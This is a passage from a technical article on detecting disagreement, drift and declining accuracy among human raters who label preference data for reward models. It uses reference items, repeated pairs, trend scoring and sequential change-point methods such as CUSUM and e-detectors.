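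Reducing the labels to a majority vote discards this information before training. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. It gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.79 when raters agreed, and still 0.66 when most of them had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58, but the model still didn't distinguish contested pairs from settled ones. A different kind of reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, was needed to do that.

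Disagreement also depends on the format of the rating task. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students judge the same material twice, once by comparing two answers and once by rating each answer separately. Overall agreement was similar, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38. But the largest disagreements were mostly on different items in the two formats, and the correlation between disagreement in one format and the other was only 0.2. A change in labeling format can therefore change which items raters disagree on, with little change in average agreement.

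For these reasons, maximising agreement is a poor goal. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that doing so can favour comparisons from which a model learns only superficial differences. When OpenAI's summarisation team left out workers with lower agreement, its reward model didn't improve.

Unanimity doesn't guarantee a reliable label either. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally. This is weak evidence that experts and crowd workers judge differently, because four interchangeable people who each pick the better answer 84% of the time would produce about 7% by chance. But it shows that two matching labels establish little about any one pair. Both groups ranked the six models in the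 dataset in the same order, so a developer who watched only the rankings would have seen no disagreement.

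## Reference items and repeated ratings

If every rater comes to favour the advice to boil, agreement between raters stays at 68%, but the share who get a hidden copy of the question about lead right falls from 80% to 20%. A developer can detect this shared shift only by comparing the raters' choices with an expert's answer, an earlier pool's labels or each rater's own earlier choices.

| Instrument | What it can detect | What it misses |
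|---|---|---|
| Hidden pairs with expert answers | Movement away from the expert's standard, even if all raters move together | Problems on pairs unlike those the experts labeled |
| Old pairs judged again by current raters | A difference between the current pool and the earlier one | Which pool was right, and trouble that only newer answers cause |
| The same pair shown twice to one rater | Careless or random choices and, over longer gaps, a changed standard | Any habit the rater applies both times |

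Exam programmes commonly check raters against expert-scored responses. They retrain or dismiss raters who miss a set threshold, or rescore their work, according to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020).

For matters of taste, such as the condolence letters, a developer could instead record how a careful panel splits on each pair. If the panel splits 60 to 40 and the current pool of raters splits 75 to 25, something has changed, even though neither choice is wrong.

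Some reference items don't need an expert to choose between two model answers. In the rating task for *QAScore* (2022), a study of computer-generated questions, nine of every 20 items were for quality control, including repeats and "bad reference" questions, though that would be far too many for routine labeling. For preference data, a developer could take a good answer, reverse one fact in it and pair it with the original.

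### How the choice of old pairs can create false drift

Showing old pairs to current raters separates a change in the raters from a change in the answers. Researchers who study testing call this trend scoring. The result can be badly wrong if the developer selects the old pairs by their old scores.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) give an extreme example in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report published by ETS, the American testing organisation where they work. Each old response had a score of 1 or 2. Current raters give a 1 to half of the responses with each old score and a 2 to the other half. The rows differ only in the selection of responses.

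| Old responses selected | Old average | New average | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a score of 1, 50 with a 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 with a score of 1, 90 with a 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 80 with a score of 1, 20 with a 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |

The current raters score in the same way in all three rows, but they appear unchanged in the first, harsher in the second and more lenient in the third. A standard paired t-test would call the last two differences highly significant, with t-values of 6.83 and −4.66. (The report's printed labels put the old scores in the columns, but the conditional probabilities are identical only if the old scores are in the rows.)

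The false drift appears because scores depend partly on luck. Responses selected for high scores include many that happened to get a generous rater, so a second rating will tend to be lower, even on the same day. A developer who reuses only pairs in which earlier raters called one response "much better" will see the preference weaken for the same reason.

Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve this. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) considers raters who repeat 90% of earlier scores of 1 and 60% of earlier scores of 0. These rates never change.

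| Share of selected responses with an old score of 1 | Raw agreement with old scores | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 |
| 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 |

Going down the table, raw agreement rises while kappa falls, so a developer could conclude that scoring had improved or worsened, depending on which statistic they used.

A random sample of old items avoids the problem, but it may contain very few examples of a rare score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national survey of American students, therefore combines proportional sampling with equal numbers from each score category. A developer might similarly want extra pairs on self-harm or medication. The results can then be reweighted to match the original distribution. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) says this gives the statistics the right expected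 value, but the usual significance tests may still not apply. A poor selection of old items can hide a real change almost completely.

### Comparing within each original score

Donoghue and Sgammato correct for this by grouping responses by the score the first rater gave them in the original period. Within each group, they compare the scores a second rater gave at the time with the scores current raters give now. They then combine the results across groups.

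The invented example below applies the method to preference pairs. Two raters judged each pair in March, and raters in June judged another sample of the March pairs.

| First March rater's choice | Second March rater chose the shorter answer | June rater chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 80% | 72% |
| Longer answer | 30% | 22% |

Both rows fall by eight points, so the June raters have moved towards longer answers. Suppose the first March raters chose the shorter answer in 60% of all pairs, but the developer selects equal numbers of pairs from the two rows. A direct comparison with the old labels then shows the share of shorter answers chosen falling by only three points, from 50% to 47%. If the raters hadn't changed, it would have shown a rise from 50% to 55%.

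Donoghue and Sgammato's best-performing way of combining the rows is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar{x}_k-\bar{y}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}$$

For responses with original score k, x̄<sub>k</sub> and ȳ<sub>k</sub> are the average second scores in the two periods, s<sub>k</sub> is the standard error of their difference, and w<sub>k</sub> is the share of all original responses that had that score. In the example, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If each percentage is based on 400 pairs, the difference is 0.08, its standard error is about 0.022, and E is 3.7. A value of E above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

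The method needs second ratings from the original period. A developer who collected only one label per pair in March can't add them in June, because a June rater may already have drifted. The shared pairs used to measure agreement can provide these second ratings if the developer keeps the individual labels.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested the method in 78,750 simulated conditions, running each 1,000 times. They varied the number of responses from 50 to 1,000, the number of score categories from two to five, and how the old responses were selected. They also varied how harsh the scoring was in each period and how sharply it distinguished good responses from bad ones.

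Ordinary paired tests raised far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers from each score category. Six versions of the within-score method had average false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.2%, however the responses were selected, and detected real changes in scoring in 75% to 79% of runs on average. The three versions that use Cliff's d had slightly less power than those based on t-tests. Cliff's d counts how often one group's scores are higher than the other's, so it doesn't treat the steps between scores as equal.

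Those power figures average over very different conditions, so they don't give the chance of detecting any particular change. The largest shifts in severity were almost always detected. Detection was much worse, especially in small samples, when only raters' ability to distinguish good responses from bad changed. This is a serious limitation for preference data, where a loss of accuracy does more harm than a general change in severity.

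In the example, if the June raters simply made more random errors, the first row might fall from 80% to 74% and the second rise from 30% to 36%. The weighted changes, −3.6 and +2.4 points, nearly cancel. Two of the six versions prevent this by squaring each row's result before adding them. Those two had slightly less power overall, and in a few conditions, mostly with only 50 responses, their false-alarm rates were between 7.5% and 10%. A developer should therefore look at the separate rows as well as the combined statistic.

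The method also can't show which period's standard was better. This often doesn't matter for exams, because the aim is to make two years' scores comparable. But a reward model trained on June's labels will learn June's standard, so a developer needs to know whether that standard is worse. To find out, experts can judge a sample of the pairs that were labeled differently in the two periods.

### Showing a rater the same pair twice

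Repeated pairs need neither an expert nor a second rater. If a rater doesn't remember the first choice, the two choices match as often as those of two separate raters with the same accuracy. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% on equally difficult pairs lowers consistency from 82% to 74.5%, so repeats can be quite sensitive to random error.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session where possible and with at least 20 other items in between. In their cost example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

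They also say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough for a reliable estimate of one rater's consistency. This seems optimistic for close preferences. At the 68% consistency measured in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 20 repeats leave a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The 100 repeats per rater in the cost example would reduce it to about nine points.

Asking raters to compare the same two responses again within a week mainly measures their ordinary inconsistency, while asking again after three months also measures any drift in their standards. If raters repeat 75% of their choices after a week but only 65% after three months, their standards may have changed. They may also have remembered more of their choices after a week, so early repeats should avoid memorable prompts.

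At any gap, repeats can't expose a rater who always picks the longer answer or copies the same chatbot.

### The study that filtered out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. The study also didn't measure consistency by repeating items.

The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Since nobody rated a prompt twice, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, then divided that by the variation expected in random groups of the same person's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

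This measure can penalise careful raters. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at every level from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 90 to a request for methods is distinguishing between them, but gets a higher ratio than someone who gives 95 to everything about self-harm. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores.

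To measure the effect on verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm.

| Raters drawn from | Verdicts that differed from those of the full pool | Share of 150 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent half | 17 | 11.3% |
| Less consistent half | 11 | 7.3% |
| Both rows added | 28 | 18.7% |

The published 18.6% therefore appears to be the sum of the two rows. If so, it is the share of prompts on which the two halves disagree. Removing the less consistent half changed 11.3% of the verdicts.

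That is still a large change, but some of it may have nothing to do with consistency. *PluriHarms* contains many borderline prompts, whose majority verdict could change if a developer removed any random half of the raters. Repeating the analysis with random halves would show how often this happens. Ghafouri and colleagues also found a continuous range of ratios rather than a separate cluster of bad raters, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who had a high ratio.

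### How many reference items a monitor needs

Suppose raters get 90% of the reference items right, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 85%. The usual choices are a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of judgments needed in each period is then

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2(0.875)(0.125)} + 0.84\sqrt{(0.90)(0.10)+(0.85)(0.15)}\right)^2}{(0.90-0.85)^2} \approx 685$$

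The 0.875 is the average of the two accuracies, and 0.125 is the corresponding error rate. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number needed.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Reference judgments needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 88% | about 3,840 |
| 85% | about 685 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 60 |

A pool of 40 raters, like InstructGPT's, could supply 685 judgments if each person judged about 17 reference items. Detecting the same fall in every individual would take 685 judgments per person, or 27,400 in each period. A rater who judges 200 pairs a week, one in 20 of them a reference item, would need more than a year to make that many reference judgments, but only six weeks to make enough to detect a larger fall, to 70%.

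*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of reference items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. The rule comes from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing the price of a product. A rater who provides 400 labels would get 20 reference items. With that few items, a rater whose true accuracy is 90% could easily score anywhere from 80% to 100%.

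Developers should therefore look for small declines across the whole pool of raters and use individual results only to find large failures. Even then, testing 40 stable raters at the 5% level produces about two false alarms per period, so it makes sense to test a flagged rater on more reference items before dismissing that person. Weekly checks add more false alarms, which a sequential monitor can control.

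The calculation also assumes independent judgments. If 40 people judge the same 17 items, the developer learns a lot about those items but less about preference pairs in general. Reusing the items in the next period removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, but raters are more likely to recognise the items.

### How raters can pass while their labels get worse

Recognition is a particular problem when the set of reference items is small. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* notes that workers encounter the same items repeatedly and flag them. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that colluding workers can exploit the limited size of such a set. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on a system for writing image captions, used a platform that never showed a worker the same control question twice, which limited how many tasks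 each worker could complete. A preference rater who sees ten reference items a week would need about 500 new ones a year.

A single rater can leak the answers to reference items by posting them in a group chat. A developer can look for leaks by adding fresh reference items that match the old ones in difficulty. If raters get 95% of the old items right but only 85% of the fresh ones, they may have learned the answers to the old ones. The responses used in reference items should also resemble the current policy's responses in length and style, because raters can recognize a short response from last year's model as a reference item.

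Expert answers can also become outdated when new instructions or medical advice change which answer is better. *SemStyle* revised or removed a few control questions that workers consistently got wrong. This is sensible when the reference answer is wrong, but workers whose judgments have drifted together can also consistently miss the same questions, and removing those questions would remove evidence of the drift. A developer should first ask another expert to judge the pair without seeing the old answer.

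*SemStyle* also turned questions on which all three raters agreed into new control questions. This provides more control questions with little extra work, but it favours easy questions and can build the raters' shared bias into the answer key.

Easy items are good at detecting random guessing. If a rater starts flipping a coin on 10% of pairs, accuracy on easy items falls from 100% to 95%. On pairs the rater would otherwise judge correctly 80% of the time, it falls only to 77%. But a rater who skips the last paragraph of each response can get every easy item right and still miss the error that decides a difficult pair. The reference set therefore needs both easy and difficult items, including some pairs in which the better answer is shorter or less polished.

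A low pass mark makes easy items much less useful. *SemStyle* used clear examples as control questions and required workers to get at least 70% of them right. On obvious two-way choices, a person who guessed on 60% of the items and got the rest right would score 70% on average. A pass is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the remaining labels, as it was for the CIFAR-10H raters who passed the attention checks but whose performance later declined.

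AI systems can also pass checks meant to show that a person is paying attention. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found that survey-taking agents built on small open models passed every attention check in a test survey. Such checks may still reveal some AI use. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that suspected AI answers had distinctive patterns on simple attention checks, and that agents often identified themselves as AI or refused to take part. A preference rater who clicks a chatbot's choice by hand shows neither of these signs, and will usually look like one of the best raters in the pool on factual reference items.

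## Change-point methods for raising an alarm

A developer who tests a rater pool's accuracy every week at the 5% level will get a false alarm about once every 20 weeks, even if the raters never change. Testing once a quarter would produce fewer false alarms, but a real decline could go unnoticed for months. Change-point methods offer a better compromise. They process measurements one at a time, such as whether a rater chose correctly on a hidden reference item, and after each one either raise an alarm or continue to the next.

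The average run length is the mean number of measurements before a monitor raises an alarm. It should be large when nothing has changed, because any alarm is then false, and small after a change, because it is then the average detection delay. Raising the alarm threshold increases it in both cases.

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give a limit on this trade-off. As false alarms become rare, no method can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

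$$\frac{\ln(\text{average run length before a change})}{D}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change one measurement provides on average. If accuracy on reference items falls from 90% to 80%, D is 0.044, and making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by at least 52 more items. If accuracy falls only to 88%, D is 0.0021 and the minimum added delay is about 1,100 items.

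### Shewhart charts

The oldest method, which Walter Shewhart introduced for factories in the 1920s, checks each new batch against a fixed limit. If a batch contains 50 reference items and raters normally get 90% right, they will make five errors on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, so the method raises an alarm at 12 or more errors.

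Stable raters reach 12 errors in about one in 310 batches, so the average run length is about 15,500 items. After a fall to 80% accuracy, each batch has a 29% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection takes about 173 items on average. After a collapse to 60%, the first full batch triggers it 99% of the time.

Shewhart charts therefore suit large, sudden drops. They assume little beyond a known normal range, and a developer can apply them to almost any statistic, including agreement between raters. But each check uses only the current batch, so six batches in a row with nine errors each would never trigger this alarm, even though the chance of stable raters doing that badly six times in a row is less than 1 in 20 million.

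### A CUSUM on reference items

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up evidence across items. Each item's weight is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is after the change than before it. For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, the weights are

$$\text{error: } \ln\frac{0.20}{0.10} = 0.693 \qquad \text{correct answer: } \ln\frac{0.80}{0.90} = -0.118$$

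After item t, the running sum is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + w_t)$$

where w<sub>t</sub> is the item's weight. If a rater starts at zero and gets one item right, one wrong, two right and two wrong, the sum goes 0, 0.69, 0.58, 0.46, 1.15, 1.84. The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Hospitals use the same kind of weights to monitor surgeons, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes.

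While accuracy stays at 90%, the sum falls by 0.037 per item on average, but it never goes below zero. Without this floor, 1,000 items of good work would take the sum to about −37, and if the rater then got worse, the sum would take more than 900 further items to reach a threshold of 4.

After the fall to 80%, the sum rises by an average of 0.20 × 0.693 − 0.80 × 0.118 = 0.044 per item. Dividing the threshold of 4 by 0.044 gives a delay of roughly 90 items. The true average delay when the sum starts at zero is shorter, about 75 items, because the floor cuts off some early downward steps. The table gives approximate average delays for several thresholds, assuming independent items.

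| Threshold | Items before a false alarm | Items to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 650 | 55 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 75 |
| 5 | 5,400 | 100 |
| 6 | 15,000 | 120 |

Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds about 23 items of delay. Wang and Xie also prove that the run length before a false alarm exceeds e<sup>b</sup> for a threshold b, but this lower bound is very loose. At a threshold of 4, it guarantees only 55 items. A developer who relied on it would set the threshold far too high, so it is better to choose the threshold by simulating the chart.

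At a threshold of 6, the CUSUM has about the same rate of false alarms as the Shewhart chart above and detects the fall after 120 items instead of 173. For one rater who judges ten reference items a week, that is still 12 weeks. For a pool of 40 such raters whose accuracy falls together, a shared chart would detect the fall in about two days and raise a false alarm about every 37 weeks.

No method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM if the rates before and after the change are exactly as assumed, but CUSUM can do much worse if the actual rates differ from the assumed ones. The sum in this example tends to rise only once accuracy drops below about 85.5%. With a threshold of 4, a fall to 85% takes roughly 200 items to detect. After a fall to 88%, the sum still tends downward, so any alarm is mostly due to chance.

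A developer can run several CUSUMs in parallel, each for a different size of decline, or use a generalised likelihood ratio chart, which at each step estimates the starting point of the decline and the new accuracy that best explain the data. The chart takes more computation because it generally can't be updated from its last value alone. The extra computation matters for monitoring internet traffic, but hardly for a few hundred reference items a week.

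### Weighted averages and Bayesian detection

An exponentially weighted moving average gives recent results more weight:

$$E_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ sets how quickly old results lose influence. With λ = 0.02, half of any change in the error rate shows up after 34 items. If the normal error rate is 10%, a limit three standard deviations above it is about 19%. A small λ suits small, lasting shifts, and a large one makes the chart behave more like a Shewhart chart. To use the method, you need to know the normal error rate, but you don't need to guess the rate after a change. The average can fall below the normal error rate, so a rater whose work gets worse just after a lucky streak starts further from the limit.

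Bayesian online change-point detection instead estimates when the last change happened. After each item, it updates the probability of every possible time for that change, including the possibility that it has just happened. A time becomes more probable if the results since then predict the latest result well. According to *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2022), two pairs of researchers independently proposed the method in 2007.

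Suppose the chance of a change before any given item is one in 1,000, and that every accuracy is equally likely after a change. If a rater who normally gets 10% of items wrong gets five of the next ten wrong, the data are 61 times as likely under a change as under the old rate. A change at that point is still improbable because its prior chance was so low. After ten errors in 20 items, the data are about 7,400 times as likely under a change, and the odds are about seven to one in favour of it.

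This method suits changes of unknown size, and it estimates when the change happened, which helps a developer decide which labels to examine. It requires a guess about how often changes happen and a model of the results between them. Raising an alarm at a 95% probability of a change doesn't guarantee any particular average run length, so a developer has to set the threshold by simulation.

### Alarms that allow the normal error rate to vary

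The run lengths in the CUSUM table are calculated for stable raters who have exactly a 10% chance of error on every item. But real items differ in difficulty, and a rater may do better on some days than others. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method that requires only an upper limit on the normal error rate.

An e-detector is a non-negative running score M that satisfies

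$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

as long as no change has happened. Here τ is the number of items seen when someone stops, under any stopping rule that doesn't use future data. One version for reference items is

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1}+1)$$

with M starting at zero, L = 2 for an error and L = 0.889 for a correct answer. After two errors in a row, M is 6.

The score works like the fortune of a gambler who adds a dollar before each item, then bets a ninth of the total on an error at odds of nine to one. An error doubles the total, and a correct answer leaves eight ninths of it. If the chance of an error never exceeds 10%, whatever the earlier results, the bets aren't favourable. The expected fortune then can't exceed the total the gambler has put in, which is one dollar per item.

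This directly gives a guarantee about false alarms. If the developer raises an alarm when M reaches 2,000, then M is at least 2,000 at the alarm, so the expected number of items before a false alarm must also be at least 2,000. The items needn't be independent or equally difficult. The inequality also holds if the developer stops for another reason, such as a contract ending, so M can still be interpreted then.

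Shin and colleagues illustrated the method with the wins and losses of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed that before any improvement the team's chance of winning a game could vary with form and injuries but was never above 49%. They set the detector to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. It raised no alarm for four seasons, then raised one in 2014–15, after the star player LeBron James had returned.

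They also ran simulations in which a rate rose from 50% to 60%, with a target run length of 500. A CUSUM designed with the new rate had a worst average delay of 91 observations, compared with 124 for the generalised likelihood ratio chart. The e-detector was competitive even though its threshold came from the general guarantee rather than a simulation of this case. It sometimes detected later changes faster than the CUSUM did.

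| Method | What the developer must supply | Changes it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | Normal range for a batch | Large, sudden drops |
| CUSUM | Error rates before and after a change | Lasting drops of about the expected size |
| Weighted average | Normal error rate and λ | Small, lasting shifts |
| Bayesian detection | Frequency of changes and a model of the data | Drops of unknown size and date |
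| E-detector | Upper limit on the normal error rate | Drops that push the rate clearly above that limit |

### Slow declines and small ones

Raters who drift or tire over months may never have a clear change point. If accuracy starts at 90% and falls by one point every 50 items, the CUSUM above doesn't begin to rise on average until after about 225 items. A chart tuned to a smaller decline would react sooner.

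The developer should compare recent accuracy with accuracy in a fixed reference period, and change that period only for a known reason, such as new instructions. Comparing the last four weeks with the four weeks before them can hide the size of a gradual decline. If accuracy falls by one point a week, the difference is always four points, even after accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%.

With enough data, a test can detect changes too small to matter. With 10,000 reference items before a change and 10,000 after it, a fall from 90% to 89% is more than two standard errors, though it may not be worth acting on. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) proposes raising an alarm only when quality has moved from its baseline by more than a chosen tolerance, such as two points. The method estimates a smooth curve of quality over time, so it is designed for gradual change. It also allows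 neighbouring errors to be correlated, as they would be if a rater performed poorly for an hour. In large samples, it limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

### When the items get harder

Suppose half of the reference items now come from a harder set on which raters have always had a 30% error rate, and their error rate on the rest is still 10%. The overall error rate rises to 20%, and the CUSUM raises an alarm after about 75 items, although the raters haven't changed.

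Surgeons present the same problem, because some operate on sicker patients. The risk-adjusted formula in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives each case its own weight:

$$W_i = y_i \ln Q - \ln(1 - \pi_i + Q\pi_i)$$

For reference items, π<sub>i</sub> is the normal chance of an error on item i, y<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and Q is the factor by which the odds of an error rise in the decline the developer wants to detect. A fall from 90% to 80% accuracy corresponds to Q = 2.25.

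| Item | Normal error rate | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | −0.025 | 0.786 |
| Typical | 10% | −0.118 | 0.693 |
| Hard | 30% | −0.318 | 0.492 |

An error is stronger evidence of decline when the item is easy, and a correct answer is stronger evidence against decline when the item is hard. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) found in simulations that this kind of chart detected changes in surgical outcomes better than a popular display that plots results case by case. They also warn that pooling results over long periods can delay detection.

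The normal error rates have to come from a trusted earlier period. If the developer re-estimates them from current raters, a decline shared across raters will look like harder items and the chart will stay flat. Getting a trusted baseline is difficult for preference data because there are no earlier ratings of the newest policy's responses. The developer could create one by first having rested raters with plenty of time judge a sample of those responses.

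### Late labels and daily cycles

Experts may need two weeks to label a reference item drawn from the newest responses, and that time adds directly to the detection delay. The wait can also distort the chart, because experts usually settle easy items first. If the chart adds items as their labels arrive, it will show good work at first and then a decline as the hard items come in. A safer chart keeps items in the order that raters judged them and advances only as far as the last date for which all the expert labels are ready. Charts of repeated pairs and of agreement between raters need no expert labels, so they can be updated without this wait.

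Accuracy may also vary with the time of day, as it did for the radiologists reading mammograms. Suppose raters have an error rate of 5% in the morning and 15% in the afternoon. The daily average is still 10%, but the CUSUM will fall in the morning and hover or climb slightly in the afternoon, and it will raise more false alarms than the table predicts. An e-detector with a 10% limit would also lose its guarantee. Raising the limit to 15% would restore the guarantee, but the detector would then be slow to detect a moderate decline in the morning.

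A better solution is to use the risk-adjusted formula with a separate normal error rate for each time of day. But this can hide a real loss of quality. If a vendor moves half the raters to night shifts, the labels get worse even though each rater's error rate is normal for the hour. A developer should therefore also keep an unadjusted chart of the whole pool.

### Thousands of raters at once

A threshold that works for one rater produces many false alarms in a large pool. If 1,000 raters each rate ten reference items a week, a CUSUM threshold of 4 will produce about five false alarms a week. If two raters a week get worse and the charts eventually detect both, about five of every seven alarms will be false.

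Raters with heavier workloads trigger false alarms more often. At that threshold, a rater who judges 100 reference items a week will trigger one about every 19 weeks, while one who judges ten will do so about every 190 weeks. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* raises the same issue for hospitals that treat very different numbers of patients. A developer can set a higher threshold for busier raters so that all raters trigger false alarms equally rarely in calendar time.

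*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) suggests that it may be more useful to control the proportion of alarms that are false than the number of false alarms. The expected proportion is called the false discovery rate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that this rate is harder to control here than in an ordinary test. Any monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if no rater ever changes. In that case, every rater flagged at the first alarm is unchanged, so stopping there gives a false discovery rate of 100%, even if the average run length is long.

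Their compromise is a limit on the false discovery rate that grows in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. The rate is at most α, the limit per item, times the expected number of items per rater when the developer stops monitoring. An α of 0.0002 keeps the rate to at most 10% over 500 items per rater, which is about a year's worth at ten a week.

Their main procedure runs an e-detector for each rater and ranks the raters by score. With K raters, it flags the top k if each scores at least K/(kα). For 1,000 raters, a rater flagged alone would need a score of five million, but ten flagged together would need only 500,000 each. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the logarithm of the score grows by 0.044 per item, dividing the logarithm of each threshold by 0.044 gives delays of about 350 items for a rater flagged alone and 300 items each for ten flagged together. At ten items a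 week, either delay would last more than half a year.

Statistics alone can't quickly find a moderately worse rater among thousands when each one judges so few reference items. To limit the number of extra items needed, the developer can use a low threshold as a first screen and give another 100 or so reference items only to raters who cross it. The final decision should be based on the new items alone, because the first set contains the unlucky streak that triggered the screen.

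The developer should chart the whole pool of raters as well as each individual rater. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that a monitor can raise a general alarm sooner if it doesn't have to identify who changed. The pooled chart suits changes that affect many raters at once, such as a team leader's new rule. If hundreds of individual charts jump on the same day, the developer should also check the reference items, since a wrong expert answer to one item counts as an error for every rater who answers that item correctly.

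### Evidence from examinations and crowd work

Exam researchers have applied control charts to human ratings for years. *Statistical process control charts for measuring and monitoring temporal consistency of ratings* (Omar, 2010) introduced Shewhart charts of the mean and standard deviation of ratings and explored their strengths and weaknesses on real and simulated data. Earlier work in educational measurement had explored only the CUSUM chart.

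A chart of average scores can detect a rater who becomes harsher, and a chart of standard deviations can detect one who starts to avoid extreme scores. Neither can reliably detect a loss of accuracy, because accuracy can fall while the average and standard deviation stay the same, as in the earlier example of four scored answers.

The testing organisation ETS has also studied how to monitor scoring over time. *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) investigated several methods that apply to both people and software. *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) extended this work to speech, using Shewhart charts among other tools. Monitoring both kinds of score is useful because a change in the human scores alone suggests that the raters have changed, while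 a change in both suggests that the answers have. The software is a poor control, though, if a developer keeps retraining it on current raters' scores.

Huang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *From Novice to Expert*, compare a crowd worker's average quality in two neighbouring windows of equal length. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, the system discards its old estimate for that worker and starts again. This is meant to detect when a worker has stopped improving, so that the system can assign tasks to the workers who offer the best quality for their cost. The experiments used synthetic workers whose quality rose and then levelled off, and did not include any whose quality fell.

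The comparison ignores the direction of the difference, so it could also flag a decline. But the published algorithm's threshold is far too strict for this purpose. Quality scores run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 1, and at a 5% error level the threshold drops below that only when each window has more than 360 scores. Detecting a fall of 0.1 would take about 36,000 scores per window. To use the idea, a developer would have to set a lower threshold by simulation and give up the proven guarantee.

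### How the detectors compare on real data

Researchers often test a new detector on simulated data that match its assumptions. Van den Burg and Williams argue that this gives the detector an unfair advantage, and they built a benchmark of 37 real series in which five people marked the changes.

*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) extended that benchmark to measurements of software speed. Eleven engineers marked changes in 174 series, and the researchers compared 25 detectors with Mozilla's existing test. That test compares up to 24 measurements before a software update with 12 after it, and raises an alarm only if the difference is large.

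| Method | Alarms that were right | Marked changes found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's existing test | 99% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Bayesian online detection | 73% | 68% | 0.67 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 27% | 0.41 |
| Shewhart | 41% | 41% | 0.32 |
| CUSUM | 37% | 33% | 0.31 |
| At least three of four offline methods agree | 86% | 75% | 0.78 |

The four online methods in the table did worse than the existing test, even though they used the best settings found on these same series, which inflates their scores. The weighted average scored about the same as a detector that never raises an alarm, which gets some credit because the scoring counts the start of each series as a correct detection. A vote among offline methods scored best, but these methods examine the whole series afterwards and so can't give an immediate warning.

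These results are limited evidence against using a CUSUM on reference items. The engineers marked about six changes per series on average, so there was no single known baseline. A detection also counted only if it came within five measurements of the marked change. Detecting a ten-point fall in accuracy after 75 items would be a good result for a CUSUM monitoring raters, but this benchmark would count it as a miss. The study is stronger evidence that default settings are risky and that a simple test with a well-chosen limit is hard to outperform.

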